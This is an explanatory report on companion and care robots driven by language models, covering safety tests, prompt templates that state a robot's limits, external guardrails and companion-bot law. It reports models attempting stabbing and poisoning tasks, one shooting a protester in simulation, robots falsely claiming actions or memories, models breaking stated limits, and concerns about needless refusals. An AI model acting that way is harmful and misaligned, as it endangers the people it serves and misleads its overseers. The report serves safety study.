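The 97% in the headline of *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) is the share of trials in which GPT-6 Astra made an attempt, not a figure for all three models. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that 20 of the 22 refusals came from one model refusing one task. That model, Fable 5.1, refused that task every time and attempted the other four every time. MolmoAct2 never refused, and did little damage only because it was bad at the tasks.

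A model might reasonably treat an order to stab a doll as harmless because a doll isn't a baby, but that excuse doesn't apply to the toaster. Although an adult who wants to misuse a toaster doesn't need a robot, a child or a confused person might give such an order without understanding it.

Refusing bad orders wouldn't prevent every accident, because a model has no grounds to refuse if it fails to recognise who is in front of it. In the simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers attribute such failures largely to models misunderstanding their surroundings.

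Models also differ in how they react to events that their instructions don't mention. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) simulated an armed delivery robot in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, while three of the five models never shot anyone. Companion robots will also meet situations that no designer anticipated, and a buyer can't tell from a robot's manner how its model will respond.

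Popular AI concludes that the machine itself needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a cap on how hard an arm can push still works if the model misidentifies a toddler as a chair. As a complementary measure, Azeem and colleagues suggest approving a robot only for a specific setting and set of tasks if nobody can show that its model is safe in general.

### The case for selling these robots with safeguards

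Supporters of deployment argue that these robots could help people who get too little company, care or teaching, and that manufacturers can reduce the risks. The evidence for benefits is limited, though some of it is encouraging.

PIRG accepts that chatbots could give children personal support alongside teachers and parents. The National (2025) reports that the group cites research in which chatbots helped children improve their language and literacy. A stuffed panda might not teach as well as those chatbots, or it might hold a young child's attention better.

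Many of the dementia studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported better mood or less loneliness, but few of the robots could talk. Zhang and colleagues' talking robot could also improve people's mood, but the study tested it in a single session, not as a treatment for loneliness.

In research on care, people did more exercise repetitions with a sociable robot than with one that made no social remarks. But robots that help patients don't necessarily reduce work for staff. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Wright in which robots meant to reduce the work of elder care increased it and left workers with fewer skills.

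Some people are still better off with a robot than without one. A housebound adult may have no other company and may fully understand the risks. Withholding the robot would then deny a benefit, even a modest one, to someone who is able to choose it. The case of Kumma also supports the argument for safeguards, since the bear became safer after outsiders tested it and its maker responded.

### The case for withholding them from children and vulnerable adults

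Opponents reply that a toddler can't weigh those risks. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told NPR that it was "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here" (Michigan Public, 2025). Her concerns in that statement include lost privacy, false trust and less time with other people.

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show the toys are safe. They had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings recommended a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that sellers must obey the law and that it supports efforts to add guardrails. eBay said it complies with the law.

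Other groups recommend different limits. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children under five and recommends "extreme caution" from six to 13, according to Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Consumer advocates have also urged US states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) objects even to a toy that never says anything unsuitable. It argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and that a talking toy takes over the part the child should supply.

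The failures that opponents cite are well documented, but the long-term harms are mostly predictions. Cross says nobody will know all the effects until the first generation raised with these toys grows up. That uncertainty supports caution for a three-year-old, who loses little by playing with an ordinary teddy bear. It is a weaker reason to refuse a robot to a lonely 70-year-old, who may not have an equally good alternative. The decision is harder for people with dementia, who may benefit as much as other older people but can't always judge the robot's advice or remember that it is a machine.

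The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Azeem and colleagues treat a robot that fails a safety test as unsafe until its makers have found and dealt with the cause. By that standard, the panda and the bunny should be withdrawn from sale, while Kumma would at least have passed the part of the test it failed in 2025.

### Missing incident data and trials

The toy tests and simulations measure what a product does when researchers look for failures. They don't show how many children in ordinary homes have heard such answers, or how many people a robot's advice or movements have injured. A useful incident register would record the product, the model version, the system prompt and what happened to the person. It would also need the number of robots in use and the hours people spend with them, because ten injuries among a thousand robots would be far more alarming than ten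 among a million.

Testing before sale can't replace such a register. If a toy gets through n independent conversations without a dangerous answer, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean conversations, that limit is 0.3%. If the failure rate were that high and 50,000 children each had one conversation a day with the toy, about 150 of them would get a dangerous answer every day.

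Measuring the benefits requires different evidence, which could come from a trial that gives some lonely adults an LLM-driven companion robot, some the same chatbot on a tablet and some a regular phone call from a volunteer. Comparing the first two groups would show what the body adds, and comparing the first and third would show whether the robot does better than a cheap human alternative. Like the trial of affectionate robots proposed earlier, this trial would need about 175 people in each group.

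Researchers could give some children an AI toy that had already passed safety tests and others an identical toy with its chatbot switched off, then compare the children's language, imaginative play and time with other children over a school year. Parents would know which toy their child had, so observers who didn't know should do the scoring.

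## Writing a robot's limits into its prompt

The robot arm that claimed to spend time near an archway had instructions to make up details about itself, and different instructions might have prevented the claim. Ashok and colleagues argue that designers should state a robot's limits in the system prompt, alongside its character. A language model has no built-in connection to the robot's body. It learned language from text written mostly by people, who can lift a cup, turn round and remember breakfast. If nothing in the prompt rules these abilities out, the model may well talk as if the robot had them.

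This approach also takes little work, since a designer can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute without retraining the model or rebuilding the robot.

### The eight components

Ashok and colleagues' template has eight components. The table applies it to an invented care-home robot that can't lift things, can't see behind itself and forgets everything after each session. The last column shows how many prompts from the ten published studies the researchers reviewed included each component.

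| Component | What it specifies | Line in the care-home robot's prompt | Prompts that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The robot's persona and social role | You are a cheerful companion robot in a care home. | 90% |
| Capability boundary | What the robot can and can't sense, remember, do or look up | You cannot lift anything or see behind you. You forget everything when a session ends. You cannot see medical records. | 0% |
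| Transparency | Whether and how the robot discloses that it is artificial and has limits | Begin by saying that you are a robot and that a language model writes your words. | 0% |
| Task | The main purpose of the conversation | Chat with residents and tell them about today's activities. | 60% |
| Expectation and failure protocol | What the robot does when it is unsure, lacks information or loses track | If you don't know something about a resident's health, say so and suggest asking a nurse. | 50% |
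| Privacy | How the robot collects, stores and uses personal data | Never tell one resident what another has said. | 20% |
| User adaptation | How the robot adjusts to a user's age, language or cognitive ability | Use short sentences. | 30% |
| Ethical red lines | Harmful, biased, unsafe or illegal responses that the robot must avoid | Never advise anyone to take, skip or repeat a dose. | 30% |

The reviewed studies used robots such as Pepper, Furhat and Ameca as language tutors, conversation partners for older people and helpers with emotion regulation. Their prompts usually described the robot's identity and purpose. None stated the limits of the robot's body or senses, or instructed it to tell users about its language model. Only two gave instructions about privacy, although several systems stored conversations or kept user profiles.

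Ashok and colleagues reviewed only ten studies, which they chose as representative examples rather than through an exhaustive search. Even if the sample had been random, finding no capability boundaries in ten prompts would be consistent with up to about 28% of all such prompts containing one. None of the ten studies used a model newer than GPT-4o. The review also covers only the prompts, and some participants may have learned about the language model from a consent form or an experimenter.

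In a more recent design, Li and colleagues write Ameca's personas with software that converts each psychological trait into constraints on embodiment as well as on dialogue and policy. But these constraints come from the character, so they don't necessarily cover what the robot's cameras can see.

### "Did I take my pills this morning?"

Suppose a resident asks the care-home robot this question, and its prompt contains only the identity and task lines. The robot might well answer, "Yes, you had them with your breakfast. Well done!" That is a plausible reply from a cheerful companion, but the robot has no evidence for it, and a resident who believed it could miss a dose. Some models would answer that they didn't know, but the designer would be relying on behavior that the next update could change.

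With the capability boundary, the robot would likely answer, "I can't tell you. I don't remember anything from before we started talking, and I can't see your records." That is honest, but the resident still doesn't know what to do and might take a second dose to be safe. The failure protocol should add "Please ask the nurse before you take any." If the resident presses for a guess, the red line gives the robot a reason not to offer one.

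The other two limits matter for similar reasons. If the resident takes a pill out of the robot's sight, the robot shouldn't confirm that the pill was taken. If the resident drops the bottle, a robot whose prompt doesn't mention lifting might promise to pick it up.

### Evidence for stating limits

Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, tested what models do when given a helper's role but no stated limits. Eight models played assistants at places such as a water park, a bar and a library. They could only produce text, but many claimed to be calling the police or fetching staff. One, playing a flight attendant's assistant, offered to fan a passenger's burnt arm "with my hand".

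How often the models made these claims depended heavily on who was talking. When two people argued in front of the model about an injury in a bar, seven of the eight models made such claims in at least 98% of runs. When only the injured person described the injury, five of the eight made them in at most 1% of runs. A robot in a busy lounge might therefore make more false promises than one in a private bedroom, although the argument version also included special instructions on reply format.

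Lee recommends stating the limits in the deployment but didn't test this. The study's nearest evidence comes from conflicts between partners, where the models made far fewer false claims, even when the story involved a knife. Lee attributes this to the models being already trained to refer people to helplines, but that doesn't show that a sentence in a prompt would work as well. The study also counted false claims about actions, not memories, so it is better evidence about a robot saying "I'll let the nurse know" than about the pills.

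The most direct test of such instructions comes from Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*. They showed models photographs of real scenes, each with an instruction that a robot should decline or query. One example was "Does the orange smell bad?", for a robot with a camera and a gripper but no sense of smell. They then tried different system prompts on 1,000 of these tasks:

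| System prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined or queried | GPT-5.4 Mini declined or queried |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With rules about when to decline | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The rules allowed the model to decline and listed reasons for doing so, such as an object being out of view or a request that required feeling an object's weight. In the template's terms, they combined a capability boundary with a failure protocol.

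This is a large improvement from a few lines of text. But the robot should have declined or queried every instruction in the test, so one that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the new prompts also made the models refuse reasonable requests. The test also didn't include longer conversations, where a prompt's influence may fade. Even with the best prompt, the models failed to challenge at least 6% of the instructions. If that rate held in a care home where residents made 50 impossible requests a day, the robot would wrongly go along with about three of them.

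### Where prompts fall short

A prompt can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does, as the experiment with agreeable personas found. The same can happen with physical limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues gave models system instructions such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to things in a picture that they could safely handle. The models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. A model may be able to repeat the 20 kg limit and still misjudge a box's weight. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which robot agents told to avoid obstacles still displaced them in most episodes.

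*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reports that the new model follows physical safety instructions significantly better than Google's previous robotics model. Jindal and colleagues found that training models to reason about stated limits made them better at staying within those limits.

Giving a model more time to reason isn't a reliable fix, though. It helped in Jindal and colleagues' tests, but Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini declined only 9.8% of the instructions at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 14.2% with reasoning off. Their ordinary prompt didn't present declining as an option, so the model may have used the extra reasoning to find workarounds. In some of the failures they examined, GPT-5.4 planned to squeeze an object to check whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch.

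The objection is weaker when the limit concerns what the robot says than when the robot has to recognise a hazard and then move safely. If the correct response to the question about pills is "I don't know", a robot that says so has done what the designer wanted. The care-home robot can't lift a resident whatever its prompt contains, so the line about lifting only stops it from promising to do so.

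Ashok and colleagues call identity instructions in a prompt "necessary, but not sufficient", because a lasting persona also requires memory and consistent cues from the body. The care-home robot can't recognise someone it met yesterday if it has stored nothing about them, however its prompt is worded. Its movements can also contradict its words. If it nods while a resident talks behind it, the resident will probably assume it can see them, even if it said earlier that it couldn't.

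If the robot were given memory but nobody updated the prompt, it would keep telling residents that it forgets everything, and they might confide in it for that reason. It would then be hiding a capability, the kind of deception that people in Rosero and colleagues' survey judged most harshly.

The privacy line may stop the robot from repeating a secret, but by the time the model processes that line, other software has already recorded the resident and may have sent the words to an outside company. Protecting that information requires changing the software or the contract with the company.

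Ashok and colleagues published the template before anyone had tested it on users. The experts at their workshop worried about deception and false claims, which supports the need for some remedy but doesn't show that this one works.

### A design and reporting aid

Ashok and colleagues present the template as a "design and reporting aid" that researchers should adapt to each robot and setting. They don't claim that it guarantees safe behaviour, and they leave tests on different robots to future work.

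This is a good answer for reporting purposes. If two studies of a "friendly" robot reach opposite conclusions, the completed templates might show that one prompt let the robot invent a past and the other forbade it. That would be useful even if the template never changed a robot's behaviour.

But a full description of the prompt isn't enough to repeat an experiment. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, ask researchers to publish the exact prompts, the model's version and the dates they used it, since a model's abilities can change. They also ask researchers to explain why they used a language model, how they evaluated it, and whether the model is a stopgap for the experiment or something they would use in a finished product.

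Matuszek and colleagues want users to be told as well. A setup guide or the robot itself could explain that a language model generates some of what the robot says and may be wrong. They also warn of "transparency-washing", in which companies publish information mainly to escape responsibility. A manufacturer could misuse a completed template this way by pointing to a red line in the prompt after the robot had crossed it.

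The answer is less convincing for design, because reminding designers to list a robot's limits helps users only if the list changes what the robot does or what users believe about it. Ashok and colleagues haven't yet shown that their template does either.

### Checks outside the model

*A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models* (2024) described a good prompt as the standard way to constrain a model then. It added a separate check on the model's small talk and reported that a robot's conversations were more socially appropriate with the check.

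Robotics researchers have since built checks on actions too. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several, including SafeGate and RoboSafe. SafeGate screens a command before the robot starts and monitors the task while it runs. RoboSafe can block a proposed action or request a new plan. Another system, ETA, returns a record of what the robot did, which could help prevent false reports that a job is finished.

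In the care home, a program could scan each reply for statements about medicines and replace them with a referral to a nurse. Better still, the robot could look up the answer in the home's medication records. That would be more useful than a disclaimer, but it would give the robot access to sensitive data, and the records might be wrong.

Other safeguards deal with movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that can stop a robot safely when someone comes too close. Google also tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is unsure. These safeguards depend partly on the model's judgement, unlike a cap on how hard an arm can push.

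Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first:

P(error gets through) = P(prompt fails) × P(check misses it | prompt fails)

Suppose the prompt fails in 10% of risky conversations. A check that misses 10% of those failures lets errors through in 1% of risky conversations. But if the check is another copy of the same language model, the same questions may cause it to fail too. If it misses half of the failures, errors get through in 5% of risky conversations.

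People can catch errors that software misses, but constant supervision is expensive. In Zhang and colleagues' well-being study, a person approved every line. A care home is unlikely to pay someone to do that all day, and that person's attention would probably wander. It would be more practical for staff to review conversations about health and for the robot to call a nurse when it is unsure. Matuszek and colleagues consider current guardrails insufficient for robots in everyday use, which is a reason to keep people involved even when the prompt is good.

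### A trial of the template

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports no known benchmark that measures how well real robots do what real users want across several sessions, so researchers would have to design their own test of the template.

Researchers could start without any residents, using one robot and one model with four prompts. The first would contain only an identity and a task, the second would add harmless filler to match the length of the full template, the third would be the full template, and the fourth would be the template without its capability boundary. Researchers would ask the robot equal numbers of questions it could and couldn't answer, then count its false claims and needless refusals. They would repeat the questions after an hour of conversation to see whether the instructions still worked. The tests should run on the robot itself, because the Claude models described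 earlier behaved much better in text than when they controlled a simulated robot.

Researchers would next give older adults a robot with either the first prompt or the full template for several weeks, then ask them whether the robot could remember yesterday, see behind itself or fetch a dropped bottle. If 40% of people with the first prompt wrongly believed that the robot remembered yesterday, the trial would need about 82 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a decrease to 20% with the full template. Nurses would still handle all real medicines, and the test questions would concern something harmless, such as whether the person had watered a plant.

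The template would have improved the robot's behaviour if the robot made fewer false claims without needlessly refusing more requests. Comparing the full template with the version without a capability boundary would show how much of the improvement came from the boundary. If people still believed that the robot remembered them, the designers would need to change something other than the prompt, such as a greeting or gesture that suggested recognition.

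## How law and standards govern companion and service robots

Manufacturers that write limits into a robot's prompt usually do so by choice. Lawmakers have begun to require some safeguards, but most of the new laws concern "chatbots" or "AI companions" and followed a public debate that was mainly about apps. Whether these laws cover a robot depends on how each one defines the product and which devices it exempts.

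### Whether chatbot laws cover robots

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition does not require a screen or a keyboard.

The law exempts a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, but only if it neither sustains a relationship over several interactions nor produces outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A robot that remembers its owner and says it is pleased to see them would lose the exemption on both grounds. The law firm ZwillGen also reads the exemption narrowly, as covering only systems that can't serve a user's social or emotional needs.

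California removed most of the remaining doubt in September 2026 by banning toys that include a companion chatbot. Under that law, a toy is a physical product, so the ban makes sense only if a physical product can contain a companion chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) includes a statement in which Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote both laws, lists robots among the toys he had in mind.

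A robot without long-term memory is harder to classify. California's definition covers systems that meet social needs, "including by" having humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship across interactions. A manufacturer could argue that a robot that forgets everything overnight can't sustain a relationship, but a regulator could reply that "including" only introduces examples.

New York's 2025 law and Hawaii's 2026 law use a narrower test. EACCNY, a business group, summarises New York's version as covering systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to count as an AI companion. New York's newer law, S9051B, drops that test and covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in "writing or sound",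 with no exemption for devices.

| Robot | California's SB 243 | New York's 2025 law and Hawaii's law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home companion that remembers its owner and asks how they feel | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A care-home robot that forgets everything after each session | Arguable | Not covered | Covered |
| A hotel receptionist that can discuss only the hotel | Exempt | Not covered | Exempt |

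The hotel robot would lose its exemption from S9051B if it could also discuss personal matters, such as a guest's divorce. Many service robots run on general-purpose language models that can respond on almost any topic, so their makers would have to limit what the robots can discuss to qualify for the exemption.

Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) also has a gap that matters for robots, because it defines a "user" as someone who has or creates an account or profile. People usually need an account to use an app, but anyone in the room can talk to a robot. A grandchild who talks to a robot registered to her grandmother may not count as a user, and so may not get the protections for minors.

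### What the twelve state laws require

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed companion-bot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The definitions in the Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation by text, audio or video.

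All twelve require some disclosure that the user is talking to AI. This is less useful for robots than for apps, because few people mistake a robot for a person. California's general notice is required only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. New York requires a notice for every user at the start of a session and every three hours after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. If a robot is always on, it isn't clear when a session starts.

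In Hawaii, an operator can meet the duty to minors with a "persistent visible disclaimer", so a sticker on the robot's chest might be enough. But the research described earlier suggests that telling children a robot is a machine changes their beliefs much less than telling them it has no feelings, and most of these notices don't mention feelings.

All twelve also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires the companion to detect such statements and refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. An app can show a button that dials the number, but a robot without a phone connection can only read it aloud, which may not help a seven-year-old or someone who can't get out of bed.

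When Tobey and colleagues compared the laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's gave minors extra protection. Common requirements include blocking sexual content, giving parents controls and preventing tactics that keep children talking. Hawaii forbids operators to let a companion discourage a minor from leaving, something two of the toys in the 2025 tests did. Connecticut forbids offering a bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The Toy Association's *AI in toys state and federal updates* notes that Washington's law also requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to AI.

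Only some of the laws restrict bots from posing as licensed professionals. Hawaii bars any statement that a companion is designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. Colorado's restrictions also cover other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers. These rules address only part of the problem, because a companion robot could give bad advice about a medicine without claiming to be a nurse.

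Most of the duties fall on the company that offers the companion to the public, usually the robot's manufacturer. Hawaii's law expressly protects a model developer from liability for a companion that another company built with its model. A small toy maker may therefore be responsible for the behaviour of a model it can't inspect or retrain.

### New York's S9051B

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026) writes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the law prohibits chatbots from using a dozen kinds of unsafe feature with anyone under 18. LaCasse gives a similar account in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

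New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits giving the unsafe features to any user unless the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a known minor. An adult whose age nobody has checked must therefore get the restricted version too. Users can declare that they are minors, but adults can't establish their age just by stating it. Operators must offer more than one way to check, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

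Several of the twelve features are ordinary parts of a companion robot's persona:

- suggesting that it is human or alive, or that it feels human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using what the user said about their health or personal life more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session

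The remaining features include sexual content, promoting self-harm and encouraging secrecy. The neurotic greeter that was grateful for its colleagues would break the rule on emotions, and the Einstein persona would break the one on posing as a human character. A robot that introduced itself as a child's teacher might imply an authority role. The law rules out what Babel and colleagues call explicit deception for minors, and much of what they call implicit deception. The restrictions apply to "outputs", which the law does not limit to words, so a robot that hung its head whenever a child left might also be making an emotional appeal.

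The rule on memory has a drawback. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using what she told it to warn her.

A feature is also covered if it produces a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, so even rare slips could be expensive. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 robots in New York homes with children, each gives 100 replies a day, and the robots claim to have a feeling in one reply in 100,000. That makes ten such replies a day, which could theoretically bring up to $250,000 in daily penalties. The attorney general may not treat a single stray sentence as a violation, but the text allows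 it.

A shared robot makes the age check harder. A phone usually has one owner, but a robot in a living room may talk to a grandmother and a six-year-old in the same minute. The manufacturer could teach the robot to recognise voices, which would mean collecting more sensitive data, or give everyone the child's version.

### California's rules for children

California combines a temporary ban on toys that include companion chatbots with detailed rules for other products. The ban covers making or selling these toys and expires on 1 January 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reported in early December that the ban had not yet started. It should start on 1 January 2027, when Californian laws passed the previous year usually take effect.

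The law defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Many sellers on Amazon have entered an age of 16 in their product listings, but a seller who recommends a talking bear for three-year-olds probably can't avoid the ban that way. Calling the product an educational aid might be a better way to avoid it, since the definition depends on play. The law doesn't forbid families to keep toys they already have.

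Companion robots that aren't toys fall under another new law, *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026). From July 2027, it requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Companies must also undergo independent audits. By default, the chatbot can't carry memories between conversations, and a child can use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so a robot in California could warn the child about the peanuts.

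Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, discouraging breaks, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. This standard is more lenient than New York's because a company can defend itself by showing what precautions it took. A company that doesn't want to check ages can apply most of the child protections to everyone, which would suit a shared robot.

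SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The replacement duties don't start until July 2027, which seems to leave a gap of about six months.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether they run on a phone or in a robot. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They apply even if distorting behaviour is not the system's objective.

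This is close to Sharkey and Sharkey's position, since the Act requires harm but not always intent. A robot that persuades a confused widow to spend her savings could violate the Act, but one that says it missed her probably wouldn't. New York's law prohibits a robot from saying this to anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, even if it does no harm.

Article 5 also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot tutor that read pupils' faces to detect boredom would be illegal in a school but not in a child's bedroom. In a care home, the same camera might be lawful for reading residents' moods but not nurses'. The rule only covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to inferring someone's mood from a transcript.

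Under Article 50, which applies from 2 August 2026, providers must design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. It usually is obvious with a robot, but under the Act's preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. Anyone who uses permitted emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it.

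The Act puts many emotion-recognition systems in its high-risk category, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were also due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. Under the European Commission's proposal for that package, the duties would start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emotion recognition, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

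Separate product rules cover a robot's body. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider psychological stress from working near a machine as well as injury. Some autonomous machines must also respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or facial expressions, and communicate what they are about to do. This makes legibility, in Dragan's sense, a legal requirement for the robot's actions, though not for its personality. The regulation exempts many household appliances that other EU rules cover, so it may apply more easily to a robot in a care home than to one in a private house.

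The new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, covers products meant for play by children under 14. It will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health, including those from digital toys. Until then, the 2009 toy directive applies, which was designed more for dolls and building blocks than for toys that use language models.

### China's measures

China's rules on humanlike AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, they ban AI tools from inducing "emotional dependence or addiction" or damaging users' real relationships. They also restrict romantic relationships between AI and children and require companion chatbots to undergo safety evaluations.

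In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft covering products and services that simulate human personality traits and interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio or video. This definition fits robots well. The draft proposed reminding users after two hours of continuous use and having a human take over if someone explicitly threatened suicide.

The draft also covered older people, whom the American laws hardly mention. Providers were to help older users name an emergency contact, and services would have been barred from imitating those users' relatives. The ban would have stopped a company from giving a widower's robot his late wife's voice, even if he asked for it.

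A ban on inducing dependence is harder to enforce than a ban on saying a particular sentence, because a regulator would need evidence that the product caused the dependence.

### Technical standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but careful manufacturers often follow them anyway. The main one for these robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers hazards such as collisions, battery problems and wrong autonomous decisions. In Europe, the authorities presume that a robot that follows the standard meets the requirements of machinery law that the standard covers.

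ISO 13482 excludes robot toys and robots that are medical devices. A companion robot for an 80-year-old might therefore fall under the standard while a similar one sold as a toy doesn't. A revision widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general. The standard still mostly covers physical safety, so a robot that meets it could wrongly tell its owner to take a second dose of medicine.

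The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published standards that address a robot's character more directly. IEEE 7014, from 2024, covers systems that emulate empathy. IEEE 7001, from 2021, sets levels of transparency for different groups of people. At one of the levels for users, a user can ask a robot why it just did something and get an explanation. That explanation would be reliable only if it came from a log of what the robot's software did.

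### One robot in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company sells the same talking robot as a playmate for six-year-olds and as a companion for people over 70. The robot remembers conversations, reads emotions from faces and tells people it missed them. The table shows how the rules would apply once the laws California and New York have passed are fully in force.

| Question | California | New York | European Union |
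|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company sell it as a toy? | Not until 2031 | Yes, without the unsafe features | Yes, if it meets toy safety rules |
| Can it tell a child "I missed you"? | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent claims of emotion | No | Yes, unless this distorts the child's behaviour and is likely to do significant harm |
| Can it say this to a 75-year-old? | Yes | Only after an age check | Yes, with the same exception |
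| Can it use a child's worries from last week? | Only if a parent turns memory on, or for safety | No | Yes, within data protection law |
| Can it read emotions from a face? | The companion laws have no specific rule | The companion laws don't ban it | At home, if the people affected are told, but generally not in schools or of staff at work |
| Must it disclose that it is AI? | To children, and to adults who could take it for a human | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, unless this is obvious |
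| Who can act against the company? | Prosecutors and injured users | The attorney general | National authorities, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |

In California, the answers about children apply to a non-toy version of the robot. New York may become stricter, because its legislature also approved a five-year moratorium on AI toys, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

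The company could build one robot for all three places by removing its memory and its claims to have feelings. That robot would be legal almost everywhere, except as a toy in California, but lonely adults might find it a much worse companion.

### Bans, recalls, duties and targeted rules

Supporters of California's moratorium say safety rules need time to catch up with the toys. Senator Steve Padilla's office argues in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that the toys on sale lack proper guardrails for the children they are marketed to. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics backed the bill, and retailers opposed it. Congressman Blake Moore has proposed a permanent national version, according to his office's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026).

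Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that a ban treats a toy with good filters the same as one with none. If no level of safety makes a toy legal, its maker has no reason to compete on safety. This objection is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against one that ends in 2031 and applies only in California, since companies can still sell elsewhere and will want to be ready when the state's market reopens.

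Bernstein (2026), in *From bans to recalls*, treats companion bots as a threat to public health, especially children's, and looks to recalls as an alternative to bans. A recall removes products that turn out to be dangerous after they go on sale. Recalls suit robots better than apps in one respect, because safety agencies already know how to recall physical products.

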